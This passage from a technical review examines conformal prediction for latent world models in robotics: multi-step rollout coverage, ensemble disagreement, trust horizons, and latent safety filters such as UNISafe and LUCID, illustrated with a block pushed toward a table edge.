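Gao and colleagues calibrate in latent space, as in the previous methods for latent states, and carry the result over to the outcomes by assumption. Their goal is a score for generators of captions and images that reflects the worst output in a 90% set instead of the average output. They train an autoencoder on the outputs $\hat Y$ of the generator, build a convex latent region with directional quantiles, enlarge it by a calibrated distance to a set $S$, and decode it. Their theorem gives $\hat Y$ a 90% chance of lying in the decoded set if, for every input $x$,

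$$\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(\hat Y, x), x) \;\overset{d}{=}\; \hat Y \mid X = x ,$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same distribution. The proof first notes that the reconstruction lies in the decoded set at least 90% of the time. The output has the same distribution as its reconstruction, so it must lie there equally often.

The condition is weaker than perfect reconstruction, since individual outputs may change as long as their distribution does not. It still fails for an outcome with noise in every pixel direction, because the reconstructions lie on a lower-dimensional surface and the outcomes do not. The guarantee also applies only to what the generator produces. If a decoded set contains 90% of the videos a world model would generate, the engineer still can't infer how often it contains the real frame. To guarantee that, she would have to calibrate on encoded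 real frames, and the condition would have to hold for real frames too.

Gao and colleagues measured coverage on synthetic data with two outcome numbers and two latent numbers, so the decoded set was not thin. At a 90% target, the latent set covered 89.5% and the decoded set 89.2%. The decoded set had an area of 233, compared with 235 for the method of Feldman and colleagues. How closely the latent and decoded coverage agreed depended on how the autoencoder was trained. When the penalty that pushes the codes towards a Gaussian was a hundred times stronger, latent coverage stayed at 88.8%, but decoded coverage rose to 99.5% and the area to 1,045. Very early in training, when reconstruction errors were large, decoded coverage fell below the target, but after ten rounds it was back up to 88.3%.

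For captions and images, they compressed feature vectors from 768 numbers to 50 and reported worst-case scores but not measured coverage. A decoded set of at most 50 dimensions in a 768-dimensional space is thin, so the measurements on synthetic data give little reason to trust its coverage.

The engineer could still use their search for the worst output to look for a latent vector whose decoded frame shows the block on the floor. Because the latent set is convex, a computer can start from many points in it and move each one step by step towards worse decoded outputs, returning it to the set whenever a step leaves it. If the search found no such vector, one might still exist. In the experiments, the worst score kept falling as the number of starting points grew, until it levelled off at around 50 to 100 points.

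### Working back from what can be observed

*Beyond Prediction* (Zheng, Zhou and Zhu, 2026) goes in the opposite direction, from a set of observable outcomes to a set of hidden causes. Its method, LatentCP, is for a hidden parameter $\theta$ that nobody measures even in the calibration data, such as the underlying rate of wildfires in a region. It requires a forward model, which is a known distribution of outcomes $P_\theta$ for each $\theta$, but assumes nothing about how common different values of $\theta$ are.

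The method first builds an ordinary conformal set $C_\gamma$ for the observable outcome, with an error rate $\gamma$ smaller than the target $\alpha$. It then keeps every $\theta$ whose outcomes fall in $C_\gamma$ often enough:

$$U = \Big\{\, \theta : P_\theta\big(Y \in C_\gamma\big) \ge 1 - \frac{\gamma}{\alpha} \,\Big\}.$$

The proof uses Markov's inequality. For the true $\theta$, the probability of an outcome outside $C_\gamma$ is at most $\gamma$ on average over all cases, so it exceeds $\gamma/\alpha$ in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of them. The set $U$ therefore misses the true $\theta$ in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of cases.

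Suppose friction under the block determines its average slide $\theta$, and actual slides vary around $\theta$ with a standard deviation of 2 mm. The 95% set for the measured slide is 25 to 35 mm. For 90% coverage of $\theta$, the method keeps every $\theta$ for which at least half of the slides would fall in this range, so the set for $\theta$ is also about 25 to 35 mm.

In tests on synthetic data, LatentCP kept its 90% coverage even when the outcome depended only on $\theta^2$, which made the sign of $\theta$ impossible to recover. Several competing methods fell short of 90%, including one that inferred a single value of $\theta$ from each outcome and treated it as a label. LatentCP's sets were larger than those of a method with access to the true parameters. Zheng and colleagues also applied it to 1,689 large Californian wildfires, where the coverage can't be checked because nobody knows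 the true rates.

With the decoder as the forward model, LatentCP would produce a set of latent states that could have led to the next frame, and the encoder would no longer define the true state. But the theorem assumes that a true $\theta$ generated the frame according to $P_\theta$, and a decoder does not generate the images of the real table. A decoder that returns one image per vector also does not define a distribution of frames until the engineer adds a noise model. The assumption is more plausible if $\theta$ is the block's position and $P_\theta$ comes from a physical model of the camera. $U$ would then be a set of positions in millimetres.

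## Coverage over many imagined steps

A planner usually makes more than one prediction. Suppose the engineer divides the push into 20 small movements and wants to know where the block will be after each one. Only the first prediction in this rollout starts from a real image.

### Why one-step sets fail in a rollout

Let $z_t$ be the latent state that the encoder computes from the real image at step $t$, and let $\hat z_t$ be the imagined one. The error at the next step is

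$$z_{t+1} - \hat z_{t+1} = \big[z_{t+1} - \mathrm{pred}(z_t,a_t)\big] + \big[\mathrm{pred}(z_t,a_t) - \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_t,a_t)\big].$$

The left bracket is the one-step residual, which a one-step set covers. The right bracket is the extra error from starting in the wrong state, and a one-step set ignores it. If the predictor stretches distances by at most a factor $L$ per step and no residual is longer than $r$, the error after $T$ steps is at most

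$$r\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1}).$$

After 20 steps, this bound is $20r$ for $L = 1$, about $57r$ for $L = 1.1$ and about $9r$ for $L = 0.9$. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) compares several methods over five recursive steps. The radius calibrated on single steps quickly lost coverage.

The engineer could calibrate a separate radius for each step, using the real errors after one step, two steps and so on. This gives step-wise coverage:

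$$\mathbb P(z_t \in C_t) \ge 1-\delta \quad \text{for each } t .$$

The block only has to cross the table's edge once, however, so she needs trajectory-wise coverage:

$$\mathbb P(z_t \in C_t \ \text{for all } t \le T) \ge 1-\delta .$$

In the five-step comparison, separate radii kept coverage high at every step but gave no such guarantee for the path as a whole.

The number of steps $T$ depends on how the model is used. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for world models in robotics, counts calls to the model instead of the robot's low-level commands. If one call predicts the result of ten commands, a movement of 200 commands takes 20 calls. Errors have fewer chances to accumulate over fewer calls, but according to *WorldArena 2.0*, a limit on calls does not show that the model stays reliable up to that limit.

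### Splitting the error budget

The older construction gives each step an equal share of the tolerated error. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) uses it to plan a robot's path among moving agents. With $n$ recorded rollouts for calibration, it works as follows:

1. At each step $t$ of each rollout, compute the error $R_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert$.
2. For each $t$, sort the $n$ errors and take the $k$-th smallest as the radius $C_t$, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta/T) \rceil$.
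3. Around each imagined state, draw a ball with that step's radius.

Each ball misses the truth with probability at most $\delta/T$. By the union bound, the probability of at least one miss in $T$ steps is at most $T \times \delta/T = \delta$.

A radius is finite only if $k \le n$. Since $n$ is a whole number, this means

$$(n+1)\Big(1-\frac{\delta}{T}\Big) \le n \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{T}{\delta} - 1 .$$

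For 20 steps, the engineer needs at least 199 calibration rollouts to get 90% coverage and 1,999 to get 99%. With exactly 199, each radius is the largest of the 199 errors at that step, so a single outlier rollout can determine it.

The sets are often larger than they need to be. If misses at different steps were independent, 99.5% coverage at each of 20 steps would give $0.995^{20} \approx 90.5\%$ for the path, almost exactly the 90% target. But in a rollout an early error carries forward, so misses tend to fall in the same rollouts. In the extreme case, where all 20 steps miss together, coverage of the path is 99.5%. For a single Gaussian number, the intervals would then extend 2.81 standard deviations on each side when 1.64 would be enough. For the length of an error with 192 independent components, the radius would be only about 6% larger than needed, because that length varies little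 from case to case.

### Transitions from the same episode

Nath and colleagues also use $\delta/T$, but they apply it to one-step residuals, and their planner carries the resulting ellipsoids forward. Each calibration case is a single transition, and an episode contains many. They assume that residuals during use are exchangeable with those in calibration, and support this by collecting transitions from randomised rollouts with varied starting states and goals.

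Transitions in one episode share a block, a surface and the lighting, so their errors depend on each other. Suppose the engineer collects 200 transitions from ten episodes of 20 steps. The threshold for $\delta/T = 0.5\%$ is the largest of the 200 errors. Suppose also that the table is slippery in one episode out of eleven, and that every error in such an episode is larger than any in an ordinary one. There is a 39% chance that none of her ten episodes was slippery, in which case the threshold is too small for every step on a slippery table. Since a new episode has a one in eleven chance of being slippery, a new transition falls outside its set about 3.5% of the time, seven times the intended rate.

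Her guarantee for the whole path still holds in this example, because the threshold is the largest of the 200 errors and therefore the largest of the ten episode maxima. If the episodes are exchangeable, the largest error in a new 20-step episode exceeds it with probability at most 1/11, or 9.1%. But if all 200 transitions come from one long episode, and each episode has its own error level, the threshold is too small for half of all new episodes. The formula requires 199 transitions in both cases.

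The reliability of the result depends mainly on the number of independent calibration episodes. With ten episodes, the true coverage of the path varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points.

### One score for each rollout

Using a single score per rollout, such as its largest error, removes both the union bound and the dependence problem. A finite threshold then requires at least $1/\delta - 1$ rollouts, which is nine for 90% coverage, regardless of the number of steps. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) gives the conditions for a similar score. Errors within a rollout may depend on each other in any way, but the rollouts must be exchangeable and come from the same closed loop of controller and system. The guarantee covers only the sampled times and is marginal over rollouts.

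Seo and Bajcsy also calibrate on the maximum score from each trajectory because transitions depend on each other. Their divergence score applies to one-step predictions, so it does not directly bound the error of a state imagined 20 steps ahead without new images.

The plain maximum has a drawback of its own. Errors usually grow along a rollout, so the last steps determine the threshold, and the early steps get the same large radius. The five-step comparison found this method conservative for that reason, especially at early steps. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, give each step a weight before taking the maximum:

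$$R = \max(\alpha_1 R_1, \dots, \alpha_T R_T).$$

If $C$ is the conformal quantile of these scores, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert \le \frac{C}{\alpha_t} \quad \text{for all } t \le T .$$

Suppose the typical error in the block's predicted position is 0.5 mm after the first movement and 10 mm after the last. If each weight is one over the typical error and $C = 1.8$, the radius is 0.9 mm after the first movement and 18 mm after the last. The plain maximum would give a radius of nearly 18 mm at every step.

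Cleaveland and colleagues use one part of the calibration data to choose non-negative weights that add up to 1 and minimise the quantile of $R$. They show that this problem has the same optimal value as a simpler one that takes about 0.2 seconds to solve. They then compute $C$ on the remaining trajectories, because the rank argument would not hold if the same data determined both the weights and the threshold.

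Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on simulated pedestrians, with 20 predictions over 2.5 seconds, and on the altitude of a simulated fighter jet, with 25 predictions over the same time. With a 95% target, the weighted score covered 95.6% of whole pedestrian trajectories on average over 100 trials, while splitting the error budget across steps covered 99.45%. For the jet, the figures were 95.3% and 99.3%. The weighted sets were smaller in both tests, by a larger factor for the pedestrians. Cleaveland and colleagues attribute the larger factor to the longer tails of the pedestrian errors, which put the 99.75% quantile needed for the split budget much further out than the 95% quantile.

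Data used for the weights is no longer available for the threshold. For the jet, using 400 trajectories for the weights instead of 100 made the sets slightly smaller, but the standard deviation of coverage across trials rose from 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points.

The models in these tests predict a position or an altitude directly. In a latent rollout, the encoder produces the true path from images recorded while the robot carried out the same actions, so the weakness of a target defined by the encoder affects every step.

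### A diffusion planner with a conformal loss

*Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty-Aware Planning with Diffusion Dynamics Model* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) is an early application of conformal ideas to a model that generates whole trajectories. Its method, PlanCP, builds on Diffuser, a diffusion model that removes noise from an entire table of states and actions at once. Diffuser doesn't generate each step of a plan from its output for the previous step, but the steps can still be wrong together.

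During training, Sun and colleagues score each trajectory by its squared distance from the path an expert took. They add the 90% quantile of these scores, with a weight of 5, to the usual diffusion loss, and use a differentiable version of sorting so that gradients can pass through the quantile. Training therefore penalizes large errors as well as the average error. This quantile does not guarantee coverage, because the scores come from the same trajectories the model was trained on.

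Sun and colleagues describe a calibrated region in the space of trajectories in their abstract, but in their tests they instead calibrate an interval for the reward that the environment returns when the plan is carried out. The environment supplies the true reward, so a collapsed encoder could not make the interval look good. But two plans with the same reward can move through very different states, and the interval does not give the position of the robot or the block at any step.

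In simulated mazes and locomotion tasks, PlanCP had a higher average reward than Diffuser on all nine datasets, often by less than the reported spread. Its reward interval was narrower on six. In the smallest maze, the interval width was 25.36 for Diffuser and 21.74 for PlanCP, while in the medium maze it was 9.08 for Diffuser and 10.22 for PlanCP. Sun and colleagues report interval widths but no measured coverage, and they did not test on real robots.

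With $\alpha = 0.1$, their formula sets the ends of the interval at the 10% and 90% quantiles of the calibration rewards, so it should contain about 80% of new rewards, not the stated minimum of 90%. In the smallest maze, PlanCP's average reward was 116.4, which is below its interval of 121.11 to 142.85. A small share of failed runs with very low rewards would produce this pattern, because they would pull down the average but fall below the interval. If so, the interval leaves out the failures that a safety engineer would look for.

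She could calibrate PlanCP's training score on held-out expert trajectories to get an actual set of paths. That score adds up the squared errors of all steps, so a single step could account for all of the allowed error. With 20 steps and an allowed root-mean-square error of 1 mm, one step could be off by 4.5 mm. The set would also describe where the expert went, and the robot may go somewhere else when it follows the plan.

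### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

Each of these constructions gives all rollouts the same radius at a given step. An engineer would prefer wider sets for the rollouts that are going wrong, and the obvious signal is ensemble disagreement. Berger and colleagues tested in *Biased Dreams* whether this disagreement follows the real error of an RSSM over many steps.

They trained Dreamer agents from images on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker move. Each agent trained for one million environment steps, with five random seeds per task. They ran everything with both an RSSM, which had 30 Gaussian latent variables, and a categorical RSSM, which had 32 discrete variables of 32 values each instead. Both had a memory of 200 numbers. The five one-step predictors learned to predict the next memory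 state without influencing the agent, and they measured disagreement as a divergence between the predictors' outputs.

To measure the physical error, Berger and colleagues trained an additional decoder that turns a latent state into the positions of the body parts, leaving out how far the agent has travelled. For a 50-step rollout, they recorded the actions the agent chose in imagination, replayed them in the simulator from the same starting state, and averaged the absolute differences between the imagined and simulated body positions. They did this for familiar starting states, which lie close to many states in the training data, and for unfamiliar ones, which they built by hand to be physically possible but unlikely. The pole task had no unfamiliar starting states.

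Without new images, the physical error grew steadily along the rollout from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. The disagreement stayed low throughout from familiar starts, while from unfamiliar starts it began high but quickly fell to the same low level. The two versions of the model behaved alike. Averages at each step are over 500 rollouts per setting.

The extra decoder was not very accurate, which might have accounted for some of the measured error. But Berger and colleagues also used it to decode one-step predictions from latent states that had just received a new image. These predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar starts their error fell as images arrived. The growth in error during pure rollouts therefore comes mostly from the rollouts rather than the decoder. Some of that growth may be due to chance, because the model samples its latent states at random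 while the simulator follows one fixed course. Ensemble disagreement is not meant to measure that kind of error.

Berger and colleagues attribute the fall in disagreement to an attractor, a region towards which trajectories move from many starting points. They generated 1,000 rollouts per model, projected the latent states onto two dimensions and drew the average movement at each place as an arrow. Rollouts from unfamiliar starts joined the main stream of arrows, which runs through states common in the training data. All five predictors were trained on many such states, so they agree there.

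In a model of a cheetah's physical state, by contrast, a rollout that started to go wrong became unstable and moved into states unlike any in the ensemble's training data, so the disagreement rose. The use of ensembles depends on errors leading to unfamiliar inputs, on which the networks disagree. An RSSM can instead return from an error to an ordinary-looking state that has little to do with the real one, so the disagreement may stay low. In the scene with the block, the rollout might show the block settling in the middle of the table, as it did in most of the training pushes, while the real block is sliding towards the edge.

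Berger and colleagues also compared the reward that the model predicted with the reward that the simulator returned, using 5,000 samples per time step. Pure rollouts, which received no new images, systematically overestimated the reward, while predictions that received new images were accurate. They plot the overestimate over the 50 steps but do not summarize it in one number. They attribute it to the trained agent spending much of its time in high-reward states, which makes those the familiar states that its rollouts return to.

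The evidence for the attractor is mainly qualitative, consisting of two-dimensional pictures of a much larger space, and Berger and colleagues leave a formal account to future work. The growing gap between error and disagreement is better supported, though only for RSSMs on four simulated tasks with dense rewards. Berger and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from how such models learn their latent dynamics, in which case a better uncertainty estimate alone would not fix it. The gap matters for UNISafe, a latent safety filter that relies on ensemble disagreement.

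### Scaling a conformal set by disagreement

A conformal set can use disagreement without trusting it. If $u_h$ is the disagreement at step $h$ of the rollout, the engineer takes

$$s = \frac{\lVert z_h - \hat z_h \rVert}{u_h}$$

as the score and gives each new rollout a ball of radius $\hat q\, u_h$. Her calibration scores contain the real errors after $h$ steps, so she notices that errors have grown even if the ensemble does not. As long as the rollouts are exchangeable, average coverage holds. It can hold while the sets fail in precisely the rollouts that have gone wrong.

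Suppose that at step 40 the error in the block's position is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 mm in 92% of rollouts. The other 8% have drifted back to a familiar state, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10 mm. The disagreement is 1 in every rollout. A 90% coverage target gives $\hat q \approx 2.1$, so every set extends 2.1 mm on each side. These sets contain the true position in 96% of the ordinary rollouts and 17% of the drifted ones, which averages to 90%.

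If the disagreement had risen in proportion to the error, coverage would have been 90% in both groups, as with a covariance network that has learned the right standard deviations. In an RSSM, the disagreement can stop following the error during a long rollout.

The weights of Cleaveland and colleagues do not help here because they adjust the radius for the step, not the individual rollout. Raising the target to 99% would widen every set to about 15 mm, which would cover most of the drifted cases but make the engineer reject many good pushes.

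The overestimated rewards make this worse, because a planner that seeks high predicted reward will tend to choose drifted rollouts. If half of the rollouts it chose had drifted, the 90% sets in the example would cover only about 57% of outcomes. Exchangeability would no longer hold. It also failed when Mittal and Gupta changed the distribution of states and actions, and the coverage of ordinary 90% sets dropped to 55.0%.

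The accurate one-step predictions in *Biased Dreams* suggest that new images limit prediction errors. The engineer could have the robot carry out a few movements, encode a new image and plan again, but she would need to know how many movements are safe to imagine at a time.

### How many steps to trust

Wang (2026), in *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models*, reverses the usual question. The user fixes a tolerated error $\varepsilon$, and the method returns the number of steps for which the rollout should stay within it. The estimate uses two measurements on held-out data, the median one-step error $\hat\delta$ and a rate $\hat\lambda$ at which small errors grow in the predictor:

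$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}(H) = \hat\delta \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} e^{\hat\lambda t} .$$

This is the bound from the start of the section with $e^{\hat\lambda}$ in place of $L$, except that $\hat\delta$ and $e^{\hat\lambda}$ are typical values, not upper limits. In one group of Wang's models, the medians were $\hat\delta = 2.65$ and $\hat\lambda = 0.185$. These values give a predicted error of 14.3 latent units after four steps and 19.8 after five, so the trust horizon for a tolerance of 15 is four steps.

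Wang corrects the error curve with conformal calibration. Each calibration audit compares a trained model's predicted horizon with its measured rollouts. For each audit, Wang finds the smallest factor, at least 1, that the error curve must be multiplied by so that the predicted horizon does not exceed the measured one. Wang then multiplies the curve of every new audit by the 90% quantile of these factors. If the audits are exchangeable, the corrected horizon is too long in at most 10% of them.

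The factor was 1.0 because the uncorrected curve was already cautious enough every time. None of 50 audits produced a horizon that was too long, which puts a 95% upper limit of 5.8% on the failure rate. The horizons were not trivially short either. The median ratio of predicted to measured horizon was 0.67, and 27% of the predictions matched exactly. All the predictions were between one and eight steps, far shorter than the 50-step rollouts of *Biased Dreams*.

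Wang started with 75 candidate audits and removed those with failed training or missing files before checking any for violations, which left the 50 audits. One family had only eight audits, and its upper limit is 31.2%. The guarantee also applies to whole audits rather than individual pushes, so an audit can be correct even when the error of a particular push exceeds the tolerance. Wang describes the result as an audit relative to the measured distribution, not a guarantee about every state the system could reach.

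Equivariance reduces the amount of calibration data needed. A model is equivariant under rotation if rotating the scene and the action rotates the latent state and the prediction correspondingly, without changing distances. If the real dynamics share this symmetry, the rollout error is the same for a scene and all its rotated versions, so a horizon calibrated on pushes in one range of directions is valid in every direction, without a union bound over directions. On a table, gravity limits the symmetry to rotations about the vertical axis. The engineer could use this for pushes in the open middle of the table, but an edge on one side breaks the symmetry.

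In a circular version of Push-T, the symmetry gave no advantage because ordinary models were already about equally accurate in all directions. In a three-dimensional manipulation task, all three equivariant models produced valid horizons after calibration on one of eight sectors. One ordinary model's horizons were too long in 40% of cases after calibration on one sector and in 11% after calibration on four. Another ordinary model's horizons were safe but more conservative.

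The remaining ordinary model had collapsed. Its median one-step error was 0.004, compared with 1.08 and 5.92 for the other two, so a trust horizon computed from that error alone would be very long. Wang's filter for unstable models excluded the collapsed model, but the formula would not have, because the horizon is calculated from error in latent space.

Wang also tested whether the trust horizon helps a planner. With the first trained encoder, planning worked best at three or four steps, about where the rollout error crossed the tolerance. This pattern did not hold across ten encoders. Planning failed at every horizon with three of them, and the best horizon for the others ranged from two to eight steps, with no detectable relation to the trust horizon. Ten encoders are too few to rule out a relation.

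The three-dimensional model also had a more basic weakness. Replacing the robot's action with zeros left its one-step error unchanged, so it was hardly using the action. When most of a scene changes little from one step to the next, a model that hardly uses the action can have a small error and a valid trust horizon, yet its predictions won't help an engineer distinguish a gentle push from one that sends the block over the edge.

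## Planning and safety filtering with latent uncertainty sets

A block sliding towards the edge of a table can become impossible to save well before it falls. To intervene in time, the engineer needs to know whether any sequence of actions would still keep the block on the table. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) compute an answer inside a world model, at first without an uncertainty set.

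### A safety value in latent space

Their method adapts Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a framework from control theory. It starts from a margin $\ell(s)$, a number that is positive while the state $s$ is safe and negative once a failure has happened. If $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$, the safety value solves

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

The value at $s$ is the lowest margin that the robot will meet from $s$ onwards if it always acts as well as possible. If the value is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.

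Suppose the margin is the block's distance from the edge in millimetres, and −5 once it has fallen. When the block lies still 30 mm from the edge, a hard push would send it over, but the robot can wait instead, so the value is 30. Just after a hard push, the block is still on the table with a margin of 10, but it is moving too fast to catch, so the value is −5.

Nakamura and colleagues wanted to prevent failures that people recognise in a picture but cannot easily write as a formula, such as sweets spilling from an open bag. They train a classifier $\ell_\mu(z)$ on images labelled safe or failed, and it supplies the margin for a latent state $z$. The world model supplies the next latent state $\hat z'$:

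$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell_\mu(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell_\mu(z),\ \max_a \mathbb E\big[V(\hat z')\big]\Big\}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes repeated updates converge to a single solution. It also shortens the warning time. Suppose a block is certain to fall, and its margin stays at 10 until the fall, when the margin drops to −5. The block's value $k$ steps before the fall is $10 - 15\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ this is negative only during the last three steps before the fall, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ during the last 40.

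The latent state in their first experiment has 544 numbers, too many to tabulate the value on a grid, so a neural network learns the value from imagined rollouts. Each rollout begins with the encoding of a randomly chosen recorded image, because an arbitrary latent vector might not correspond to any image. It ends after 25 steps, before the predictions drift too far from the training data. Training also produces a safety policy, which picks the action with the highest value. The filter lets the robot's ordinary controller act while the value is positive and otherwise substitutes the safety policy's action. Later versions check the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. The ordinary controller can be anything, including a person with a joystick.

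For a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, a grid computation gives the true set of states from which a collision is unavoidable. The learned filter identified this set with an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. In manipulation, the safety policy reduced safety violations by 63.6% compared with a policy trained by imitation. When a human operator used a real Franka arm to lift an open bag of sweets, the filter corrected movements that would have caused a spill.

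Nakamura and colleagues point out that even an exact solution would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. The robot does its best to avoid failure within its own representation of the world. If the model predicts that the block will stop short of the edge, the value is positive and the push goes ahead.

### UNISafe: unfamiliar predictions as failures

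Such optimism is most likely where the model has seen little data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a car and two forbidden regions, one of which the car never enters in the training images. When the model simulates the car driving into that region, the simulated car jumps to a safe place elsewhere, so a value function trained on such rollouts rates the region as safe.

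After the jump, the imagined latent state looks ordinary, much like the drifted rollouts in *Biased Dreams*. UNISafe therefore scores the transition, meaning the current latent state together with the action. An ensemble of $K$ networks, trained on the same recordings as the world model, predicts the next latent state. Each network $k$ returns a Gaussian distribution $p_k$, and the score is

$$u = H_2\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k} p_k\Big) - \frac1K\sum_{k} H_2(p_k), \qquad H_2(p) = -\log\int p(z)^2\,dz .$$

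$H_2$ is a form of entropy, which grows as a distribution spreads out. The difference removes the spread that every network predicts for itself, which reflects noise in the outcome, and leaves the disagreement between them. For two networks that predict one number with standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $m$ apart, the formula gives

$$u = \log\frac{2}{1+e^{-m^2/(4\sigma^2)}} .$$

With $m = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, the score is 0.38. With $\sigma = 3$, it falls to 0.05 because the means differ by less than one standard deviation. If the networks make identical predictions, the score is zero however noisy the outcome is.

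The filter then adds the score to the latent state and uses the margin

$$\min\big\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\big\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ a positive constant. A transition with a score above $\epsilon$ now counts as a failure, just like a fallen block. The rest of the reachability computation stays the same, so the filter also overrides actions after which the robot could no longer avoid an unfamiliar transition.

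Conformal prediction sets $\epsilon$. Nobody has a sample of everything that is missing from the training data, so Seo and colleagues calibrate on familiar trajectories alone. They treat the trajectory as the unit of calibration and use a high quantile of its transition scores as its nonconformity score. The aim is

$$\mathbb P\big(u < \epsilon \mid \text{the transition is familiar}\big) > 1-\alpha .$$

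This guarantee limits false alarms, assuming that new familiar trajectories come from the same distribution as the calibration trajectories. It applies to the ensemble's score on encoded images, not to the block's position, and it does not limit how many unfamiliar transitions go undetected. For example, an ensemble of identical networks would meet the guarantee with any positive threshold, because it would always score zero and never give a warning.

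The number of real hazards the filter catches therefore depends on the ensemble. UNISafe can handle the fall in disagreement that Berger and colleagues found in rollouts from unfamiliar states. Its safety value records the worst margin along the whole rollout, so one early warning is enough. Their rollouts from familiar states gave no early warning, however, so nothing would trigger UNISafe in those cases.

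Seo and colleagues tested the filter on three vision-based tasks, in simulation and on a real Franka arm. In one, a person steers the arm to pull blocks from a Jenga tower, and the training data lacks most of the ways the tower can fall. They report that the filter recognised risks early, prevented failures despite the limited coverage of the training data, and chose backup actions that kept the robot in familiar situations. The evidence that the ensemble is useful on these tasks comes from the trials, because the conformal threshold alone gives no guarantee about novel hazards.

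### LUCID: an adversary inside a calibrated set

A familiar situation can also be dangerous if the same action sometimes ends badly. In Seo and Bajcsy's example, a robot serves a fried egg from a spatula. The same movement may slide the egg onto the plate or flip it over, depending on the amount of oil on the spatula, which the camera does not show.

The value of Nakamura and colleagues averages over the model's predictions and can hide such outcomes. Suppose a push leads to a state with value 10 nine times out of ten and to a state with value −5 otherwise. The average is 8.5, so the filter allows the push. Seo and Bajcsy's system, LUCID, assumes the worst within a set $\mathcal F(z,a)$ of possible predictions:

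$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal F(z,a)} \mathbb E_{z'\sim p}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

A distribution $p$ over the next latent state belongs to the set if it meets two conditions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, f_z(\cdot \mid z,a)\big) \le \epsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \mathbb P_{z'\sim p}\big(s_{\mathrm{OOD}}(z') > \epsilon_{\mathrm{OOD}}\big) \le \alpha_{\mathrm{ood}} .$$

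The KL condition keeps $p$ within the calibrated ball around the RSSM's prior $f_z$ described earlier, and the familiarity condition limits how often $p$ may produce unfamiliar latent states. A separate network estimates the density of the training latent states and provides the score $s_{\mathrm{OOD}}$. Calibration sets both thresholds from trajectory maxima.

An adversary network searches for the worst distribution in the set by shifting the parameters of the prior, given the latent state and the action. It is trained to lower the safety value, with a penalty when the shifted prior leaves the set, while the safety policy is trained to raise the value against this adversary. The filter overrides any proposed action whose value under the adversary is zero or less.

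The condition on familiarity matters because an adversary can stay close to the prior and still reach unrealistic states. If it keeps the prior's covariance, a radius of 10 nats lets it move the mean by up to $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ standard deviations in any direction. The latent spaces have around a thousand dimensions, so some of these directions lead to states that no real table would produce. The classifier's output is arbitrary in those states, so an adversary trained to find low values will find them there.

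Seo and Bajcsy measured this effect on a simulated car that drives at 1 m/s and must avoid a circle of radius 0.25 m. In one version, the steering randomly reverses. In the other, a disturbance of up to 0.3 m/s along each axis pushes the car off course. They trained an RSSM on 4,000 trajectories of images, calibrated both thresholds on another 1,000, each at an error rate of 1%, and compared the result with the true set of doomed states on a grid. In the table, "refused" is the share of safe states that the filter labels unsafe, and "missed" is the share of unsafe states that it labels safe.

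| Version of the filter | Reversing steering: refused | Reversing steering: missed | Pushed off course: refused | Pushed off course: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUCID | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Average over the model's predictions | 0.6% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| Worst of ten samples from the model | 5.7% | 2.6% | 16.2% | 1.7% |
| LUCID without the familiarity condition | 38.1% | 0.1% | 75.9% | 0.0% |
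| LUCID with half the calibrated radius | 1.1% | 13.6% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| LUCID with twice the calibrated radius | 12.6% | 2.2% | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibrated straight-line distance | 79.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 25.0% |

Without the familiarity condition, the filter refuses up to three quarters of the safe states. The set without this condition and the set with twice the radius both contain the calibrated set, so they cover at least as many real outcomes. A test of coverage alone would therefore not have revealed the unnecessary refusals.

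The straight-line distance version replaces the KL ball with a ball around the mean prediction. It is calibrated the same way but still refuses most safe states in one setting and misses a quarter of the unsafe states in the other. Seo and Bajcsy explain that such a ball can include nearby states that the dynamics would never reach and exclude distant states that they would reach. However, a calibrated ball should exclude only a few real outcomes, so an incomplete search by the adversary may have contributed to the misses.

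Sampling several outcomes and guarding against the worst one is simpler, but ten samples will miss an outcome with a 1% probability about 90% of the time. The filters controlled the car in 1,000 trials, half of which would fail under the worst disturbance. The averaging filter failed in 11.4% of trials with reversing steering and 21.8% with the car pushed off course. The worst-of-ten filter failed in 6.1% and 3.4%, respectively, and LUCID failed in 3.8% and 2.1%.

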